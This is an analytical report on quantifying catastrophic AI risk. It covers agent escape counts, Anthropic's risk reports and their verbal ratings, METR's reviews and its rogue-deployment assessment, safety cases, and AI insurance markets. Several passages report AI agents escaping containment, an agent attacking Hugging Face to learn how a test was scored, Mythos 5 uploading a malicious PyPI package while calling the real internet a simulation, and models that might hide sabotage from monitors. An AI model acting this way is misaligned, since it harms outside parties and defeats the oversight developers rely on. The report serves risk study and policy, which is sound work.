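Estimating the escape rate also requires a denominator, such as the number of test runs. Four escapes in 400 runs would be alarming, whereas four in 4 million would suggest that containment usually works. An annual count does not require the number of runs, but it cannot show whether an increase comes from weaker containment or more testing.

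Suppose a regulator learns that AI agents escaped four times in a year, each independently. The standard 95% interval for a small count puts the true average between about 1 and 10 escapes a year. If the chance that an escape turns into a catastrophe is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the yearly risk is between about 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 10. Most of this range comes from the uncertainty about escalation. Nuclear analysts can calculate the chance that an incident escalates because they know which safeguards were still working, but there is no accepted event tree leading from an escaped agent to a catastrophe.

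METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. One analyst might infer that they would have stopped once they had the answer, and assign a low chance to escalation. Another might argue that agents willing to attack an outside company for a test score could do much worse for a more important goal. Experiments that recreate the incident in a sealed environment, with different goals and safeguards, could help decide between these views and narrow the range of estimates.

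Near misses can test a developer's assumptions sooner than a catastrophe-free record, which would have to last thousands of years to support a very low risk estimate. If a fault tree puts the chance of any escape at 1 in a million per year and an agent escapes in the first year, the tree is almost certainly wrong. The developer should then look for what the tree left out, such as an incorrectly entered setting or a route through which isolated agents could communicate.

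These estimates depend on honest reporting. American nuclear plants have to report significant safety events to the NRC, but Ziosi and colleagues describe the main AI incident databases as voluntary and incompatible with one another. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more escapes than one that does not, so it may look more dangerous. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to report the number of test runs, the model involved, the safeguard that failed, how long the failure went unnoticed and what stopped it. The data would also need frequent updating, because developers fix the flaws that let one model escape and then test a more capable model behind the repaired safeguards.

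## What developers' own risk reports estimate, and what reviewers found

Frontier AI developers know more than outsiders about how often their models misbehave and how well their safeguards work, so they are well placed to estimate the risk. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. Its reports of February and August 2026 have much of the structure of a quantitative estimate, but they state their conclusions in words.

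### What Anthropic's policy requires

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced risk reports. For each danger, Anthropic has to describe the threat, present evidence about its models' abilities and behaviour, explain how effective its safeguards are, and assess the remaining risk. It also has to give an overall assessment, explain whether the benefits justify the risk, and disclose important changes to the safeguards described in the previous report.

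The policy does not require a probability, but Anthropic's website (2026) describes the reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". A bank supervisor or an insurer would not accept a rating of "low" as quantification.

The policy requires outside review only if the report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed too much from the public version for readers to properly judge its conclusions. Crossing the threshold roughly means that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. When review is required, reviewers receive a nearly complete text, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

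Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. One revision allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review when the policy does not require one. Another clarified that a model does not cross the research threshold if overall progress is steady, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. This clarification makes a compulsory review less likely. Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed the threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

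### Eight routes to catastrophe

Anthropic published its second report on 14 August, describing its models as of 15 July. It covers three dangers: misaligned models in sensitive positions, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A model is misaligned if it acts on aims or reasoning that its developer would reject. The section on misalignment, which has the most formal argument, covers Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

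Anthropic lists eight ways in which such a model could contribute to a catastrophe. They fall into four pairs.

| Aim | First route | Second route |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken safety research | Hold back effort across many projects | Sabotage selected projects |
| Help future misaligned models | Hide back doors in software | Tamper with training data |
| Escape control | Copy itself to outside computers | Keep running unnoticed inside Anthropic |
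| Undermine other institutions | Interfere with research at other AI developers | Interfere with decisions in major governments |

In February, Anthropic included "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of sabotage. The August analysis excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, as the blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The two ratings therefore cover different sets of events, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the risk has grown. Thezvi also finds it odd that cyber attacks are not among the main dangers.

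The August report contains facts an outside analyst could use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with models over eleven months without bioweapon filters. An analyst who had assumed the filters screened all traffic could correct that assumption, but would still have to estimate how many contractors might have misused the models.

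### A formula filled in with words

Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. It first separates the harm from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately, and the harm that arrives by a route outside the eight. It rates both as low. It then divides the remaining harm among three kinds of misalignment: the kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that would appear in a wide range of situations (pervasive), and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular circumstances (context-dependent). For each kind:

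expected harm = P × H × U

P is the probability that the misalignment exists, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The total for the eight routes is the sum of the three results.

| Kind of misalignment | P | H | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, combined with H | Low, combined with P | Low |

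The numbers in the report mostly describe the models. For example, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic does not convert these capability scores into a probability of harm.

Some invented numbers show how much the words leave open. To keep the calculation simple, let H be the chance per year that the misalignment would cause one defined catastrophe if no safeguard stopped it. Suppose that known misalignment certainly exists, that H is 1 in 10,000 for it, and that safeguards prevent 90% of the harm. Suppose also that P × H is 1 in 10,000 for the context-dependent kind, again with safeguards that prevent 90%. Each of these contributes 1 in 100,000 per year. For the pervasive kind, let P be 1% and U be 50%:

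if H = 0.1: 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005

if H = 0.001: 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.000005

The total is about 1 in 1,900 per year in the first case and 1 in 40,000 in the second. Both totals are compatible with Anthropic's ratings, because the two cases differ only in a number that Anthropic did not rate.

The blogger thezvi disputes a different part of the table, U. He argues that if pervasive misalignment existed, Anthropic would have failed to detect it, so its safeguards would be unlikely to prevent the harm. Raising U from 50% to 100% at most doubles the total in this example. The disagreement is reasonable, but settling it would help much less than estimating H.

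### What the argument depends on

Anthropic's central claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade its oversight. If this is true, the absence of observed sabotage is good evidence that there is little sabotage. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims fail if this one is false.

Anthropic also argues that a model would probably need several attempts to cause serious harm, that many would happen where the company monitors activity, and that the company would notice at least one. If monitoring has an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, it will catch at least one of 50 attempts about 99.5% of the time. But if there is also a 5% chance of a blind spot that hides every attempt, the figure falls to about 94.5%, and more attempts could not raise it above 95%.

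There is some evidence of such blind spots. By thezvi's account, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one of Anthropic's evaluations, and in three cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests. The blogger also argues that preparing for eight named routes is weak evidence of safety against a ninth, because the developer could not have built defences for a route it had not considered.

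### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated misalignment risk repeatedly. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first assessment and served as practice for the later ones. *Alignment Risk Update* (Anthropic, 2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview in April, and a June assessment accompanied the release of Mythos 5.

| Date | Rating |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
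| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | "Remains" low |
| August 2026 | Low, rather than very low |

In June, Anthropic wrote that its assessment "remains that risk is low", although its April rating had been "very low". It appears to use "low" sometimes to include "very low" and sometimes to mean the next level up. The February report has the same ambiguity. Anthropic rated three of its four threats as very low, with or without a qualification, and one as low with substantial uncertainty, then summarised all four as low. Someone who read only the June and August ratings might think nothing had changed.

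Anthropic changed its estimate to "low" in August because it had become less certain, although its claims about the eight routes, taken at face value, would support "very low". In its documentation for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes this uncertainty to recent disclosures about how models behaved in cyber security tests. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the setting as a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the transcript to make this clearer, the model still took offensive actions.

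Uncertainty is a sound reason to raise a rating. By Ord and colleagues' reasoning, the overall risk increases when an argument is more likely to be flawed, even if its conclusion stays the same. But "low rather than very low" could mean that Anthropic doubled its estimate or multiplied it by a hundred.

The April rating shows the opposite problem, because the risk rose while the main label stayed the same. If "very low" covers everything from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, the risk can rise almost a hundredfold and keep the same label. Cox found this range compression in risk matrices.

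### Two readers of the same word

Suppose two board members are deciding whether to release a model. Their company's report rates the yearly chance that the model will cause an epidemic with 20 million deaths as "low". They agree that the model would also save 10,000 lives a year through better medicine, but one understands "low" as 1 in 100 and the other as 1 in 100,000.

| | "Low" means 1 in 100 | "Low" means 1 in 100,000 |
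|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 200,000 | 200 |
| Lives saved a year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of the epidemic within ten years | 9.6% | 0.01% |
| Compared with a limit of 1 in 50,000 per year | 500 times the limit | Half the limit |

The first director expects the release to kill, on average, 20 times as many people as it saves, and the second expects it to save 50 times as many as it kills. They would also disagree about a stricter filter that halved the risk but blocked some medical research, so that the model saved 1,000 fewer people a year. The first director would expect the filter to prevent 100,000 deaths a year and insist on it, while the second would expect it to prevent only 100 and reject it.

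Both could approve the same report without noticing that they disagreed. If each had written down a probability, they would have seen the disagreement at once and could have asked the report's authors whose estimate was closer.

Anthropic's judgement about benefits has this difficulty, since in a February report it cited its low risk ratings in concluding that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". The first director would probably want far more evidence of benefits than the second before agreeing. The report does give a number in a footnote, which uses a 50% rise in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of a very large increase. That rise would add 1 in 200 to a risk of 1 in 100, but only 1 in 200,000 to a risk of 1 in 100,000, so the percentage is not informative without the starting risk.

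A developer that prefers to describe risks in words could publish the probability range that each term stands for, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does when it defines "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10%. AI developers would need much finer categories for catastrophes, perhaps like the nine bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use. They would also have to state whether each probability applies to a year, a model's lifetime or some other period.

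### METR's review of the February report

In May 2026, METR published a review of the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had judged that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this judgment.

Some of Anthropic's evidence came from a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse, and a framing that could influence the results. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to questions like these. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer.

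Small surveys can seem more conclusive than they are. If a company asks 20 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could replace them and all say no, the 95% confidence limit still allows for up to about 14% of its researchers thinking the answer is yes. Even a perfect survey would only measure researchers' opinions, which may be wrong.

METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had concentrated on whether the model could fully automate research, but AI could substantially speed up AI research before that point and contribute to the same dangers. A larger survey about full automation would not fill this gap.

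METR accepted the rating because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the report's evidence. The tests are better evidence than the absence of public reports, since a company that had automated its research might not disclose it.

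It is unclear how closely METR and Anthropic agree. If Anthropic meant 1 in a million by "very low" and METR meant 1 in 10,000, their estimates would differ by a factor of a hundred, but both could endorse the same sentence. METR could check the evidence and the reasoning, but it had no figure to confirm or correct.

Reviewers also depend on access that most outsiders lack. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR says it reused material from a previous review, including five passages missing from the public version of a report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. According to thezvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not use its power to request an outside review for the August report.

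### METR's own assessment of four companies

METR has also assessed the risk directly, in a trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI internally.

METR assessed whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find and stop it. It expected potential rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

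The report's summary gives no probability for this conclusion, and "plausibly" could describe very different ones. If means, motive and opportunity each have a 50% chance, given the ones before, the chance of all three is one in eight; at 10% each, it is one in a thousand. Even a precise probability would be only the first part of a risk estimate, because METR assessed whether agents could start a rogue deployment, not how often they would or how much harm would follow.

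METR acknowledges the trial's limits. The companies could not veto the final report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But a company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, so outsiders could not have known if another company had joined and left. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It says it made these choices partly because it needs good relationships with the companies. The conclusion is therefore more useful for understanding the industry in early 2026 than for judging any one developer.

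The other large developers come closest to a risk estimate in their policies' definitions of severe harm, and only some of these definitions give an amount. A developer could turn such a definition into a risk threshold by adding a probability and a time period.

### Joining a safety case to an estimate

Anthropic's reports resemble safety cases more than the loss models of banks and insurers. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim depends on smaller claims, each backed by tests, records or further argument. A safety case therefore includes the reasons for its conclusion, whereas an estimate of how likely a harm is can be a number without reasons. However, a safety case may not define how much risk counts as "safe enough".

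*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the work behind Anthropic's trial report, of which Bowman was first author. The analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced about 60 pages on nine routes to catastrophe. Researchers had expected safety cases to rest on one of three claims: a model cannot do serious harm, does not try to, or cannot get past its safeguards. Bowman found these categories inadequate for today's models, which can already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring.

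Anthropic also recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that, for example, their models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. It admits that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment is. Numerical estimates would make those differences easier to see, though they would not remove them.

A developer could combine the two methods by making a risk threshold the main claim of its safety case. Suppose it claims that the yearly chance of a catastrophe through sabotage is at most 1 in 50,000. It might support this with three smaller claims:

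- the chance that the model makes a serious attempt in a year is at most 1 in 500;
- monitoring misses at most 1 in 20 such attempts;
- at most 1 in 5 missed attempts leads to a catastrophe.

Multiplying the three gives exactly 1 in 50,000. Each claim then needs its own evidence. To check the monitoring, the developer could secretly plant 59 realistic sabotage attempts. If monitoring catches all of them, the result supports a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. If the true miss rate were 1 in 4, the overall risk would be 1 in 10,000, and everyone could see that this was five times the developer's limit. The claim about how often the model attempts sabotage is harder to test and would probably depend on expert judgement.

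The structure of the safety case also shows where several claims rely on the same assumption. Here, the first two rely on the model being unable to hide its intentions. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it can, in which case it has a 1 in 10 chance of making an attempt during the year and monitoring misses 90% of its attempts:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.00018

This adds a risk of about 1 in 5,600 per year, nine times the entire limit. The 59 planted attempts would not reveal the problem unless they were hidden as well as such a model would hide its own. A developer that wrote its safety case this way would have to defend the 1% figure, and reviewers who thought it too low could show how much a higher one would change the result.

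## What insurers can price in frontier AI, and what they cannot

An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it has a stronger reason than most developers or reviewers to estimate it accurately. Some people therefore hope that insurers will produce the estimates that developers have not published, and charge careless developers more. So far, insurers have priced a few narrow AI risks, such as a tool making more errors than its maker promised, and have begun to exclude many others from coverage.

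### How an insurer builds a premium

A premium has three main parts:

premium = expected loss + charge for tail risk + expenses

Suppose 1,000 companies each buy a $1 million policy against errors by AI software, and each has a 1% chance per year of claiming the full amount. The expected loss is $10,000 per policy, or $10 million in total. Selling and running each policy costs the insurer another $3,000.

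The charge for tail risk pays for capital, the money an insurer keeps for years when losses are much higher than average. Suppose the insurer wants to survive 199 years out of 200, the standard for European insurers, and its investors expect a 10% annual return on its capital. It needs enough capital to cover the difference between losses in a 1-in-200 year and losses in an average year. The cost depends on whether the insured companies' losses are independent or all come from the failure of one AI model that they share.

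| | Independent losses | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of a year without claims | 0.004% | 99% |
| Loss to survive (1-in-200 year) | $19 million | $1 billion |
| Capital beyond the expected loss | $9 million | $990 million |
| Tail-risk charge per policy | $900 | $99,000 |
| Premium per policy | $13,900 | $112,000 |

Few companies would pay $112,000 a year to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1 million. When losses are independent, good and bad luck largely cancel out across the pool, more so as the pool grows. With 4,000 independent policies, the tail-risk charge roughly halves. But if the policies share a model, adding more of them only increases the total loss in a disaster.

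Correlated losses can still be insured if an insurer can pool enough unrelated disasters. A hurricane also damages thousands of houses at once, but a reinsurer can combine it with earthquakes and floods elsewhere. If the reinsurer covered 100 groups like this one, each relying on a different model that fails independently, the premium would fall to about $16,000. With only five models, it would be about $32,000. Most businesses rely on a handful of developers, whose models may share weaknesses, so even the second figure could be too low.

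A small shared risk is more dangerous to the insurer than a large one because it is easier to overlook. Suppose only a tenth of each company's 1% risk comes from the shared model. The model then fails once in 1,000 years, too rarely to affect a 1-in-200 standard. The required sum is $18 million and the premium is about $13,800, slightly less than if all the losses were independent. But if the model failed, the insurer would owe $1 billion and could pay less than two cents on the dollar. Value at risk similarly misses the loss a trading desk could take from selling protection against a rare default.

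Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They consider dependence on a few models the only new obstacle to insuring AI, since insurers are already familiar with the others, such as intentional wrongdoing. Their comparison uses what insurers say publicly about their products, not the wording of signed contracts, so it cannot show which claims insurers would pay.

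### What insurers exclude and what specialists sell

Most ordinary business policies neither mention AI nor rule it out, which insurers call silent cover. If an AI agent deletes a customer's records, the company's existing liability policy might pay, even though the insurer never charged for that risk.

Insurers are now preparing to close this gap. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI this year. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 such exclusions filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI.

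These numbers probably overstate how much cover has disappeared. An insurer that files the same wording in 40 states may add 40 to the count, and approval only gives it the option of using the exclusion. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusions. The exclusions can also be very broad. W. R. Berkley proposed one for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder might lose cover merely because someone alleged that AI was involved.

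A few specialists sell policies that explicitly cover AI. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, reports that Munich Re covers AI model errors up to $50 million. CSIS reports limits of $25 million at Armilla and $50 million at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents.

Munich Re's policy covers the kind of AI risk that insurers can price well. The insurer and the customer agree on an error rate for a particular tool, and the policy pays if the tool does worse. If a tool makes 200 errors in 10,000 realistic test cases, its error rate is about 2%, with a 95% interval from 1.7% to 2.3%. An insurer can base a premium on that estimate and check the estimate within months, provided that the cases in actual use resemble the test cases. Insurers have no comparable test for estimating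 the yearly chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic.

The largest developers need far more cover than these policies offer. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, while lawsuits against it could cost billions. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money to cover its own losses. Some large technology companies do this through a captive, an insurer they own. A captive can make a company plan for losses, but the company still bears the risk, and no outsider has money at stake on the estimate of those losses.

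In July 2026, AIUC published *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which describes insurers' exposure to AI agents as largely unpriced. Rosanes writes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that AIUC found more than 90% of this exposure may be silent. The Wall Street Journal attributes a similar figure for AI risks generally to the broker Aon. The percentage describes how the exposure is divided between types of policy, not how many dollars insurers could lose. AIUC expects explicit cover with limits in the billions to be achievable by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates.

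Nearly everyone making recommendations about this market also earns money from it. AIUC sells the certification and cover that its report favours, and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose employers would benefit from more cover, helped write the report. The insurer Testudo, whose head says that billions of dollars of cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth", sells AI insurance. Marsh, which called exclusions a "backward step" in a letter to insurers, is a broker for the companies that would lose cover. The Bloomberg Law article advises companies to review their policies, and Hunton, the law firm that republished it, advises policyholders. Their claims may still be true. The reported policy limits are easier to trust than forecasts of market growth because a buyer can check a limit by asking for a quote.

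### What Anthropic told investors about insurance

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its stock market listing is less optimistic. In a passage quoted by National Law Review, the company warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It adds that it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also quotes the capacity warning.

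The warning includes no probability or amount. Companies going public routinely list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the passage is weak evidence that Anthropic considers a catastrophe likely. It is better evidence about the insurance market, because Anthropic has tried to buy cover and has no obvious reason to exaggerate its scarcity to investors.

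Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has already incurred a loss that insurance did not fully cover, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company's prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses, however large.

Anthropic can pay for many ordinary losses itself. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes the prospectus as showing $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A $50 million policy would add about 0.04% to that. It would be more useful as a signal, because an insurer that has tested a model and accepted some of the risk gives customers and investors an outside opinion. But that opinion covers only the losses in the contract, up to the limit, so an insurer with $50 million at stake has no more financial reason to worry about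 a $50 billion disaster than about a $50 million one.

Liability insurance also pays only when the law holds the policyholder responsible. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that without liability, insurance will probably not make developers bear the costs they impose on others. CSIS notes that, except for intellectual property claims, OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to a business customer to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a customer that pays $200,000 a year loses $30 million because an AI agent makes a mistake, the developer owes at most $200,000 under such a cap. Its insurer therefore has little reason to count the other $29.8 million when setting the premium.

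### Did cyber insurers make companies safer?

People who expect insurers to discipline AI developers often point to fire insurance. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its standards still shape building codes. Cyber insurance is a more recent and less encouraging precedent.

In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The government hoped insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, then offer lower premiums to companies that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that this mostly did not happen. The market grew and helped companies cover their losses from attacks, but did little to prevent attacks.

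Insurers relied mainly on questionnaires. A company could truthfully report using multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, while leaving some old accounts unprotected. Checking would have required expensive technical inspections, and insurers competing for customers had little reason to pay for them. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, most insurers simply set premiums by a company's revenue and industry.

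This discourages investment in security. Suppose two companies have the same revenue, but one has a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million and the other has a 4% chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges each $25,000, before expenses and the charge for tail risk. If the riskier company spent $10,000 a year to become as safe as the other, it would cut its expected losses by $30,000, but its premium would stay the same, so the insurer would get the benefit. The safer company pays $15,000 more than its expected loss and may drop its cover, a problem economists call adverse selection. If only risky companies remain, the insurer has to charge $40,000.

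Insurers did not become especially good at measuring cyber risk either. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they raised premiums sharply. Old claims had become a poor guide to new ones because attacks went unreported and criminals changed their methods. Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers may avoid collecting detailed incident data because people suing their customers could obtain it. *AI Insurance Won't Save You*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, describes cyber premiums as consistently mispriced because insurers generally had little idea what caused serious losses.

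Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* takes the opposing view, arguing that multi-factor authentication became standard partly because insurers were nervous about cyber risk. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers sometimes require it, but the two sides disagree about how much this achieved. The disagreement is hard to settle because companies also had their own reasons to improve security as attacks became more common. As with FAIR, settling it would require comparing losses at similar companies with and without the requirement.

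Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that cyber insurance also started small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. That growth is good evidence that insurers can build a market around a new technology, but it does not contradict Schwarcz and Wolff, who accept that the market grew. An insurer can earn a steady profit from badly protected companies if premiums are high enough.

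CSIS is more hopeful. It agrees that cyber insurance did little to improve security, but blames the lack of audits, shared incident data and common standards, and wants governments to help establish all three for AI. Schwarcz and Wolff also want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests, but expect insurers to add little of their own. CSIS thinks insurers could use this information to reward safer companies. An AIUC employee, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, treats it as an open question whether insurers will spread good practice or "merely shield their policyholders from liability".

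Insurers could inspect frontier AI developers more thoroughly than typical cyber customers because the premiums would be much larger. An insurer that charges a small company $25,000 cannot spend $100,000 inspecting its network, but one that charged a developer 3% of a $300 million coverage limit would receive $9 million and could afford months of testing. There are so few developers that an insurer could inspect them all, provided they gave it enough access. But with so few developers, the insurer would also have hardly any claims to learn from and very few customers across which to spread a large loss.

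### Backstops for nuclear accidents and terrorism

When insurers have refused to cover very large, correlated losses, governments have sometimes taken on part of the risk. American insurers were unwilling to fully insure commercial nuclear power in the 1950s, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the act, each plant now buys about $500 million of cover from a pool of private insurers. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large American reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The act limits the industry's liability to the combined total of roughly $16 billion, and Congress would decide what to do about any further losses.

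Each operator therefore pays for the others' accidents and has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. A similar levy on AI developers would be possible, but five developers would have to promise more than $3 billion each to raise $16 billion. That would cover the roughly $10 billion in damage caused by a computer worm like NotPetya, but not the $100 billion events that some forecasters consider possible.

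CSIS reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modelled on the nuclear system. It shares his concern about very large losses but doubts that the nuclear rules would transfer easily. The United States has only about a hundred reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, so it would be clear where an accident had happened and who was responsible. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies in different industries, and each might argue about whether the model, the software built on it or a careless employee was to blame.

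Terrorism insurance had a similar crisis. After the IRA bombed London's financial district in 1992 and 1993, reinsurers withdrew and the British government helped set up a shared pool called Pool Re. The United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses. After a large attack, each insurer pays claims up to a deductible based on its premiums, and the government pays most of the rest. If total insured losses stay below a legal threshold, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later premiums.

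Suppose the government pays 80% of losses above $50 million on the 1,000 policies that share one model. If the model fails, the insurer pays $50 million plus 20% of the remaining $950 million, for a total of $240 million. It needs much less capital, and the premium falls from $112,000 to about $29,000. Taxpayers take on a 1% yearly chance of paying $760 million, an expected cost of $7.6 million a year unless the government recovers the money.

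A backstop can make cover affordable, but it gives the insurer less reason to measure the largest losses, since someone else will pay for most of them. A government could reduce this problem by charging for its share of the risk, but it would need its own estimate of how likely those losses are.

### A yearly loss scenario for AI

Every year, under the American terrorism insurance programme, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack, such as a car bomb in Atlanta, and asks insurers what it would cost. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the government to run a similar exercise for AI. Carpenter also co-wrote the earlier proposal to pair scenario writers with underwriters. The new proposal would give that task to a public body and most of the insurance industry.

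In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and the kinds of buildings affected, and that the cloud service returns within 168 hours. Insurers estimate their total losses, then calculate how much they and the government would each pay. In an earlier scenario involving nuclear power plants, estimated losses came to more than $240 billion.

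Insurers have had to take part since 2017, except those with less than $10 million in relevant premiums, and at least 90% of those asked have responded. The programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year. An estimated 700 or more firms took part in the government's exercise in 2017, compared with 57 in a voluntary exercise at the insurance market Lloyd's of London in 2023.

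An AI version of the exercise could describe a hidden flaw in a widely used model, how many companies use the model and how long they need to switch to another. Many insurers do not know which of their customers depend on that model, so they would have to find out. Even a rough answer would help an insurer decide how many such policies it can safely sell. Repeating the exercise each year would show whether the dependence was growing.

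As with the car bomb, insurers would estimate the cost of a scenario but not its probability. Their figure would be the same whether the scenario had a one-in-a-million chance of happening or a 1% chance. The government would have to obtain the probability separately, perhaps by asking several groups of experts.

Insured losses can also differ greatly from total harm. Suppose an AI failure costs businesses $100 billion, of which insurers would pay $40 billion this year. If AI exclusions remove half of that cover next year, insurers would report only $20 billion for the same failure. Someone looking only at insured losses might conclude that the danger had halved. An AI exercise should therefore collect estimates of total damage as well as insured losses, although insurers know less about losses they do not cover.

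Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe could be much larger than the attacks in the existing exercise and could set off others. But they argue that many of the components would be familiar, since insurers can use what they know about a pandemic or a power cut whether or not AI caused it. This argument is convincing for events that resemble earlier disasters, but much less so for a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, where insurers have no special expertise.

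### Harms that money cannot compensate

Insurance can pay for a damaged factory or replace a company's lost income. After a death, it can support the family but cannot compensate the person who died. Courts and insurers still put dollar amounts on deaths, and the money is usually available when there are few victims. At $10 million per death, the rate implied by xAI's definition of severe harm, all of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would cover about 13,000 deaths. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people, the central figure in Righetti's bioterrorism model, would cost $25 trillion at that rate. No developer or group of insurers could pay that, and many of the institutions needed to arrange payment might be in crisis themselves.

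Other harms are uninsurable even if everyone survives. Schwarcz and Wolff count the loss of enormous numbers of jobs among the risks that nobody can insure. Workers might receive public support, but they may have no legal claim for an insurer to pay. If a small group used AI to seize power permanently, it could also control the courts that would have to order compensation.

An insurance policy that paid out only after human extinction would be worthless because nobody would be left to compensate, so its price could not be used to estimate how likely extinction is. Financial markets have the same limitation. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor choosing between them can therefore ignore that possibility, even if it is quite likely.

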